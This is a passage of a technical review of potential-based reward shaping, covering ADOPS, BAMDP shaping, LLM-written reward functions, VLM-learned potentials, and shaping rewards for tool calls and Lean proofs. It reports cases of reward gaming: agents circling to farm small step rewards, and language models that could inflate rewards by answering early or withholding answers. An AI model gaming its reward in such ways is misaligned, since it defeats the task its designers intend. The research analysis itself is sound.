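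PBIM and GRM make the total bonus independent of the agent's choices, which is more than policy invariance requires. For example, doubling every task reward adds a shaping reward that depends on the agent's actions but leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and GRM would cancel this added reward. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces ADOPS, a method that corrects a bonus only where it would change how an action compares with the agent's current policy.

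The agent keeps separate value estimates for the task reward, V_E and Q_E, and for the bonus, V_I. At each step, the program calculates how far the total value of the action falls short of the total value of the state:

Ω = [V_E(s) + V_I(s)] − [Q_E(s, a) + F + γV_I(s′)]

It then adds a correction F₂ to the bonus F:

- If Q_E(s, a) < V_E(s), then F₂ = min(0, Ω − δ), where δ is a tiny positive number.
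- If Q_E(s, a) ≥ V_E(s), then F₂ = max(0, Ω).

If an action is worse than the current policy by task reward alone, but the bonus makes it look at least as good, the program reduces the bonus until the action looks slightly worse. If an action is at least as good as the current policy by task reward alone, but looks worse with the bonus included, the program raises the bonus.

In a middle cell of the four-cell grid, the exact optimal values are 1 for going to the goal and 0.09 for moving back to S. The bad expert adds a bonus of 1 for moving back, raising its value to 1.09. Therefore Ω = 1 − 1.09 = −0.09, and ADOPS reduces the bonus to just under 0.91, the limit found earlier. It would leave a bonus of 0.5 unchanged. With exact optimal values, ADOPS thus enforces the condition that Skalse and colleagues proved for a single known task.

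A learner does not have the optimal values, so the practical version uses estimates for its current policy. It therefore also assumes that the estimates become accurate and that training does not settle on what Forbes and colleagues call an unstable policy. A policy is unstable if changing one action in one state gives a policy that is strictly better under any mixture of the two.

The bad expert also shows why the second assumption is necessary. If the agent always shuttles, its policy earns no task reward, so V_E = 0 in the middle cell. Shuttling is worth 1.10 in bonuses, and the rule raises the value of entering the goal from 1 to 1.10. The two options are tied, so the agent may never switch. If it enters the goal even occasionally, V_E rises above the task value of moving back, and the rule starts to reduce the bad bonus.

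Before the agent has earned any task reward, its estimates of that reward may all be equal. If they are, the first case never applies and the program never reduces a bonus. This is useful when the bonus leads the agent to explore, but it doesn't protect against bad advice that keeps the agent away from every task reward. ADOPS makes extra assumptions, but it doesn't need episodes that end or bonuses that are independent of later actions.

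### Montezuma's Revenge

The largest test trained PPO agents with an RND bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards. The agents needed the bonus to score consistently, but it also encouraged them to seek out danger. The test compared the corrected bonus with the uncorrected one and did not include an agent without a bonus.

| Method | Runs | Result compared with the uncorrected bonus |
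|---|---|---|
| PBIM, both versions | 1 each | Never scored |
| GRM with D = 1, both versions | 10 each | Significantly worse |
| Fading bonus based on PIES | 20 | Worse at the end, just short of significance |
| ADOPS | 20 | Higher average, but not significantly |
| ADOPES, which phases the correction in | 20 | Significantly better |

PBIM failed because of the powers of γ in its final deduction. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of up to 4,500 steps, the deduction multiplies the earliest bonuses by more than 10¹⁹, compared with at most about 600 in DoorKey. The agents learned almost immediately to stand still. GRM did best with the shortest delay, which keeps the deductions small but soon lets the agent learn that the bonus gains it nothing in the long run.

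The PIES agents did well at first, but their scores fell as the bonus approached zero halfway through training and never recovered. This version reduced the bonus within the reward, whereas the original PIES keeps advice in a separate table, so the experiment did not directly test the original method. Forbes and colleagues attribute the early success to the smaller bonus. A version of ADOPES that started with half the usual bonus also learned faster than the other ADOPS agents.

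All these methods are designed to preserve the optimal policies, at least by the end of training, yet their results differed greatly. With PBIM and GRM, an agent that has learned the values correctly has no lasting reason to seek novelty. ADOPS lets it keep earning more by exploring, as long as this does not reverse the ranking by task reward. The slow learning therefore came from how the earlier methods achieved invariance, not from invariance itself. However, ADOPES applies the full correction only at the end of training, so the best result came from agents that trained mostly with a partial correction. The test also compared scores, which cannot show whether any agent found an optimal policy.

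### Potentials that depend on what the agent has learned

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object to PBIM's deduction on other grounds. What an agent discovers in one episode can still be useful in the next, so a bonus for information should not disappear when the episode ends. They treat learning itself as a larger decision process, in which the state includes everything the agent has observed since training began. The potential φ(h) can then depend on this history h, and the shaping reward is

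F = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_(t−1))

In this larger process, a policy is a complete learning algorithm, because it determines how the agent acts after every possible history. Lidayan and colleagues prove that shaping of this form never changes which learning algorithms are optimal on average over a given range of tasks. They also extend the 1999 necessity theorem by showing that any other form changes the optimal algorithms in some case. The guarantee that optimal algorithms stay optimal is useful for meta-learning, in which one program trains another to learn.

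Ordinary learners get only an approximate guarantee, which requires a potential that never decreases during training and has an upper limit. Over an episode of N steps, the shaping rewards add up to γ^N φ(h_(t+N)) − φ(h_t), so the agent can gain only by raising the potential. As the potential levels off, the possible gain shrinks. Therefore, for any margin, after some point in training, any policy the agent adopts because it maximizes the shaped return has a task return within that margin of the best possible. The theorem does not bound how long it takes to reach this point.

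In one example task, only one of 100 levers gives a reward. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried. Once it has tried them all, the shaping reward is the same for every pull and cannot affect its choice. In the experiment, agents with this potential tried more levers than agents without shaping and still settled on the lever that gives the reward.

Lidayan and colleagues trained agents with PPO in Mountain Car and compared three ways of using the car's distance from the bottom of the valley, with ten runs for each. Agents that received this distance directly as a reward learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it ended the rewards. Using the distance as a state potential preserved the optimal policy but did not speed up learning. A potential based on the greatest distance so far, smoothed over time, helped the agents reach the goal sooner, perhaps because it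 did not penalize them for rolling back to gain momentum.

Lidayan and colleagues also built an eight-state version of the noisy TV problem. With a strong enough curiosity bonus, Q-learning agents watched the TV's random images instead of collecting the reward. They replaced the bonus with two potentials, one for unfamiliar states and one for the best accuracy the agent's predictions had reached so far. Watching random images cannot keep improving that accuracy. With these potentials, the agents found the reward faster than without any bonus.

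### No tests with bad advice from outside

None of these papers tests its method with an outside adviser who recommends the wrong actions. The closest tests are the cliff test with the RND bonus and the noisy TV test. In both, the bonus distracted the agent, but it was not designed to reward moves away from the goal.

The bad expert in the four-cell grid does that. If an agent using PBIM shuttled for all 100 steps at γ = 0.3, the final deduction would exceed 10⁵¹. GRM with D = 1 would deduct only 3.33 after each bonus of 1. These figures, calculated from the formulas, suggest that a policy-invariant method can still be unusable with bad advice.

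## Advice from language and vision models

A pretrained language model can give advice on almost any task that a designer can describe in words. Getting this advice takes little effort and no expert, but its quality varies between requests, and the designer doesn't know in advance which answers are good. The designer can have the model write the whole shaping reward, or limit the harm from its mistakes by using it only to build a potential.

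### Reward functions written as code

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write shaping rewards for 13 tasks as short Python functions. Each function takes the agent's latest step and facts such as the agent's position and what it is carrying, and can return any number. Such rewards are generally not potential-based, and Wang and colleagues do not claim policy invariance for them.

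Nine of the tasks were sparse-reward MiniGrid puzzles, such as DoorKey, and four were simulated robot tasks. The agents learned with PPO, usually in ten runs per task, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a new function for each run. The table shows average success rates at the end of training in five of the puzzles, before and after the language model revised its code in a repair procedure.

| Task | No shaping | First version of the code | Revised code | Hand-written reward |
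|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 by 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The average success rate of 58.3% in DoorKey comes from very uneven results, which depended almost entirely on which function the language model wrote. The standard deviation of success rates was only 0.3 percentage points across ten agents trained with the same function, but 47.5 points across ten agents trained with different functions and the same random seed.

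Wang and colleagues found two common kinds of failure. In reward flooding, small rewards for ordinary steps add up to more than the task reward. One function for DoorKey gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles to collect it, like the bicycle rider. It solved the task in only about 5% of episodes. In the other kind, the code used the task's interface incorrectly, for example by using the wrong number for an action. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to guide the agent.

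The repair procedure first trains an agent for 500 episodes. If the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds in fewer than 20% of episodes, the program warns of flooding. If the average reward and the success rate are both below 0.1, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. The language model then receives the results and any warning, and rewrites its code. After up to three rounds, an agent trains from scratch for 3,000 episodes.

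This procedure can discard bad advice, but the final agent always trains with one of the written functions. In LavaGap and FourRooms, it would have done better with none. If the candidates included the unshaped task, as Zhang and colleagues' selection method allows, the program could train the agent without shaping when none of the functions helps.

### What the repairs contributed

Longer training does not explain the gains. Agents trained without shaping solved DoorKey only 4.7% of the time, even with as many episodes as the whole repair procedure used. The content of the feedback mattered more. When the language model received only the numerical results, the revised functions led to success rates of 68.6% in DoorKey and 11.5% in KeyCorridor. When it also received a fixed list of common mistakes, without a diagnosis of its own code, the rates were 87.6% and 70.7%. Adding the diagnosis raised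 both averages further, but not by a statistically clear margin.

In a stricter comparison, Wang and colleagues gave the language model the list of mistakes and a full description of the interface before its first attempt. They then compared each first version with its revision, using three language models.

| Language model | DoorKey, first version | DoorKey, revised | KeyCorridor, first version | KeyCorridor, revised |
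|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With the full description, the code no longer contained invalid actions or undocumented fields. Better instructions at the start could therefore provide much of the benefit of the repairs.

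The warnings could also be wrong. In KeyCorridor, turning off the flooding warning raised the average success rate over three runs from 71% to 100%. In two simulated running and hopping tasks, the program had no measure of success, so it recorded a success rate of 0, and high returns then set off the flooding warning in every round. The language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. For the hopping robot, agents with the revised rewards reached a return of 525, compared with 882 for unshaped agents that trained for the same total number of episodes.

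### A potential learned from pictures

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, use a pretrained model only to build a potential. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, compares pictures of the task. After 10,000 steps of exploration without advice, the program picks random pairs of images from the agent's experience and asks which one comes closer to a goal such as "Open a drawer." A small neural network then learns a score r for each image, such that the probability of preferring image i to image j is

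exp(r_i)/(exp(r_i) + exp(r_j))

The potential converts this score to a number between 0 and 0.9:

Φ(s) = 0.9/(1 + e^(−r(s)))

The potential is 0 in terminal states. The shaped reward for reaching the goal stays positive because the task reward there is 1. The program collects 20 more comparisons every 4,000 steps and retrains the network. A run of a million steps needs only about 5,000 comparisons because the small network supplies the potential at every step.

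Müller and Kudenko tested the method on seven tasks with simulated robot arms, using soft actor-critic (SAC) and five runs per task. When the task was to press a button or open a window, every shaped run came close to the best policy within about 200,000 steps, while many unshaped runs never found the goal. Learning also improved in three kitchen tasks, but more slowly and less reliably. The unshaped agents could store a million past steps for retraining and the shaped agents only 200,000, so the potential may not explain the whole difference.

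Using the learned scores directly as an extra reward helped about as much as the potential-based form in two tasks, but interfered with learning in three others. Both sets of agents had the same storage limit, so this comparison gives better evidence for the potential-based form.

The vision-language models were often wrong. Müller and Kudenko compared the models' answers with the true distances to the goal, using all ordered pairs of 100 images per task. Accuracy ranged from 48% to 75%, while always choosing the image in the same position would score 49.5%. Accuracy was 54.7% for opening a window, yet learning was much faster on that task.

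The published counts may explain why such a low accuracy was enough. In the window task, the model chose the second image in 94% of comparisons, whatever the images showed. Because the order of the images is random, this bias does not favour any particular state and mostly pushes the potentials closer together. In the other 6%, it chose the first image and, calculating from the counts, was right about 90% of the time. In the drawer-opening task, it was right only about a third of the time when it chose the first image, and the potential helped only slightly.

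A further test replaced the vision-language model with a program that knew the true distances and gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Over 20 runs of a door-opening task, agents learned faster when more of the answers were correct. Even when every answer was wrong, so that the advice consistently pointed away from the goal, the agents learned to open the door. The paper is inconsistent about how much wrong answers delayed learning. It describes agents given mostly wrong answers as worse than unshaped agents early in training, but also describes all the shaped agents as better. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even wrong advice may have improved exploration. The difference in storage could also have contributed.

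### When stored rewards use an old potential

Müller and Kudenko justify changing the potential during training by citing Devlin and Kudenko's theorem on dynamic potentials. That theorem covers an agent that loses the same potential when it leaves a state as it gained when it entered. SAC instead trains repeatedly on stored moves from many episodes, so it can learn the value of entering a state from one visit and the value of leaving it from another.

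In this example, an update raises the potential of a state B from 0.2 to 0.8, and there is no discounting. The table shows the reward the learner can receive for passing through B, depending on how the program treats stored moves.

| Treatment of stored moves | Entering B | Leaving B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all old rewards, with an entry from before the update and an exit from after it | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
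| Recalculate only the potential of the state entered | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Recalculate both potentials | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

In the first two cases, the learner gets a penalty or bonus for passing through B, which can change the best route. In the third case, every stored move uses the same potential, so this is ordinary static shaping.

Müller and Kudenko's algorithm recalculates every stored shaping reward after each update, which most naturally means recalculating both potentials in each reward. If so, their method preserves the optimal policies, but not for the reason they give. Each update starts a new static problem, to which the 1999 theorem applies. The dynamic theorem is unnecessary because no stored reward combines an old potential with a new one.

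The series of static problems still does not guarantee that the learner converges. For a learner with a table of values, Wiewiora's equivalence shows what happens at each update. The learner behaves like an unshaped one whose values in state s suddenly change by

Φ_new(s) − Φ_old(s)

Changing the potential gives the learner new advice, but it also disturbs the values already learned. Those values can settle only if the changes in the potential shrink to zero. Müller and Kudenko acknowledge that frequent changes may hinder convergence, and Bahrpeyma describes how the speed of adaptation relates to the learner's stability as unresolved.

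### Scores for progress towards subgoals

In the framework of Hounwanou and colleagues, a language model divides the task into subgoals. It then scores each state s from 0 to 1 according to how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal g. Multiplying this score by a constant c gives the potential Φ(s, g), and the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

The proof assumes that these rewards telescope, but under this formula they don't fully cancel when the subgoal changes. Suppose that c = 1 and the agent completes a subgoal, so that s′ scores 1 for the old subgoal and 0.1 for the next one. The agent gains γ on arrival but loses only 0.1γ (0.1, discounted by one step) when it leaves, so it keeps a bonus of 0.9γ. If the language model later makes a new plan that repeats a subgoal, the agent could collect this bonus again. Scoring the state the agent enters against the new subgoal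 g′, as in γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), would restore the cancellation.

The three-state calculation could not reveal this problem, because its potentials depended only on the state. It does show the effect of not setting the final state's potential to 0. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the optimal value fell from 0.90 to 0.90 − 1 + 0.81 = 0.71. The 0.81 is the final state's discounted potential. The optimal policy stayed the same in that task, but it could change in a task with several possible endings, as in Grześ's example with two goals.

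Hounwanou and colleagues also ran a small pilot in a 6 by 6 version of DoorKey, with three runs of 30,000 steps. They turned shaping off by setting c to 0, because scoring states with a 14-billion-parameter language model on an ordinary processor would have taken weeks, so the pilot did not test whether shaping speeds up learning. Agents that received the language model's subgoals succeeded in 9.3% of episodes, compared with 28.1% for plain PPO, but the runs were too few and too short to establish a difference.

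In the pilot, the language model wrote subgoals such as "Move down to reach the wall", but the program that checked for completion looked for phrases such as "unlock the door". None of the subgoals counted as complete, so the agents stayed on the first one throughout. With shaping turned on, the potential would have kept scoring progress towards that first subgoal. In a separate test on 20 tasks, the model's plans covered 55% of the subgoals people wrote and added about five unnecessary ones per plan.

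### Rewarding a language model for useful tool calls

Researchers also use potential-based shaping as a guide when they train language models. In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images. The model can write code that crops or enlarges part of an image, which can help, change nothing or turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A reward based only on the final answer does not show which of these happened.

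Their program asks for an answer just before the model runs its code, and again after the model has reasoned about the result. An automatic checker scores each answer 1 if it is correct, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is missing. If Φ is this score, the reward for using the tool is

Δ = Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)

where s₁ and s₂ are the states before and after the tool call. A call that corrects a wrong answer earns 2, and one that leaves the answer unchanged earns 0.

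Taking the difference keeps the model from earning extra reward by writing its answer early. If the program added the two scores, an early answer could raise both, because each check would copy it. When Feng and colleagues trained a model on the sum, its reward rose quickly at first but ended below that of ordinary training. That model averaged 67.5% accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 72.0% for the full method. Across all twelve benchmarks, the full method averaged 68.1% and the best comparable agent 63.7%. The agents used different training procedures, so this gap does not isolate the effect of the tool reward.

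Feng and colleagues point out that Δ has the form of a shaping reward with γ = 1, but they do not claim that the whole method preserves the optimal policies. One reason they give is that the extra answers only approximate the value of a state. The theorem allows any fixed potential, however inaccurate, but the model's own answers determine Φ, so Φ changes as training changes the model.

The other reason is group normalization. The method builds on GRPO, so it measures each Δ in standard deviations from the average of several attempts at the same question. In a group of eight, a Δ of 2 becomes 2.65 if the other seven attempts score 0, but only 1 if four attempts score 2 and four score 0. The training signal therefore depends on the other attempts, and a gain in potential at one point no longer has to match a loss at another.

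The formula also leaves out part of the telescoping sum. Full potential-based shaping would reward the reasoning before the tool call with Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the original question. Without that term, a model that reasons badly at first and then corrects itself with the tool earns 2, while a model that is right throughout earns 0. The difference stops the model from gaining by writing its answer early, but the model can still gain by withholding it. The final-answer reward limits this incentive because its weight is 1, compared with 0.15 for the tool reward. The program also switches off the tool reward when Δ is negative and penalizes misleading calls through the final-answer reward instead.

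### Rewarding the steps of a proof

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, train language models to write proofs for Lean, a program that checks mathematics. A Lean proof is a sequence of commands called tactics, and Lean can identify the first tactic that fails. Every tactic in a valid proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05 and the rest score −0.1. The training method subtracts the success rate of all attempts at the same theorem from each score, then adds the result to the usual GRPO signal for the whole proof at the first token of each tactic.

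The table shows the share of problems that STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter model, solved within 32 or 64 attempts. MiniF2F and ProofNet are standard sets of theorems.

| Further training | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 56.7% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
| Reward for whole proofs | 55.7% | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| Rewards for whole proofs and tactics | 57.1% | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |

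The tactic scores gave small gains over whole-proof rewards in three of four comparisons and none in the fourth. Kim and Yun motivate the design with an ideal potential, the probability that an unfinished proof will end in success, which rises with each valid tactic and falls to zero at the first error. They claim no formal guarantee because they neither know nor estimate this probability.

They also note that, for any single proof, one can work backwards from the scores to a potential whose differences match them. However, this potential depends on how the proof ends. Suppose two proofs begin with the same two tactics, and the third tactic completes one proof but fails in the other. If the potential is 0 at the end of each proof, then after the two shared tactics it must be −1 in the first proof and 0.1 in the second. A state potential must give the same unfinished proof the same value in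 both cases, so the theorem does not cover these scores.

How the program uses the scores is a further obstacle. Potential-based rewards cancel when a learner adds up all later rewards, but Kim and Yun apply each score only to its own tactic. When they added up the later scores instead, the model solved 57.5% of MiniF2F problems in 64 attempts, down from 59.2%. Subtracting the success rate also makes the signal for a tactic depend on the results of the other attempts.

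Lean's feedback identifies errors reliably but gives little information about progress. In one attempt at an olympiad problem about an unknown function, the model substituted nine pairs of numbers into the given equation and then called a tactic that could not handle the remaining goal. Lean accepted all the earlier steps, so they received only the milder penalty, although they had brought the proof no closer to completion.
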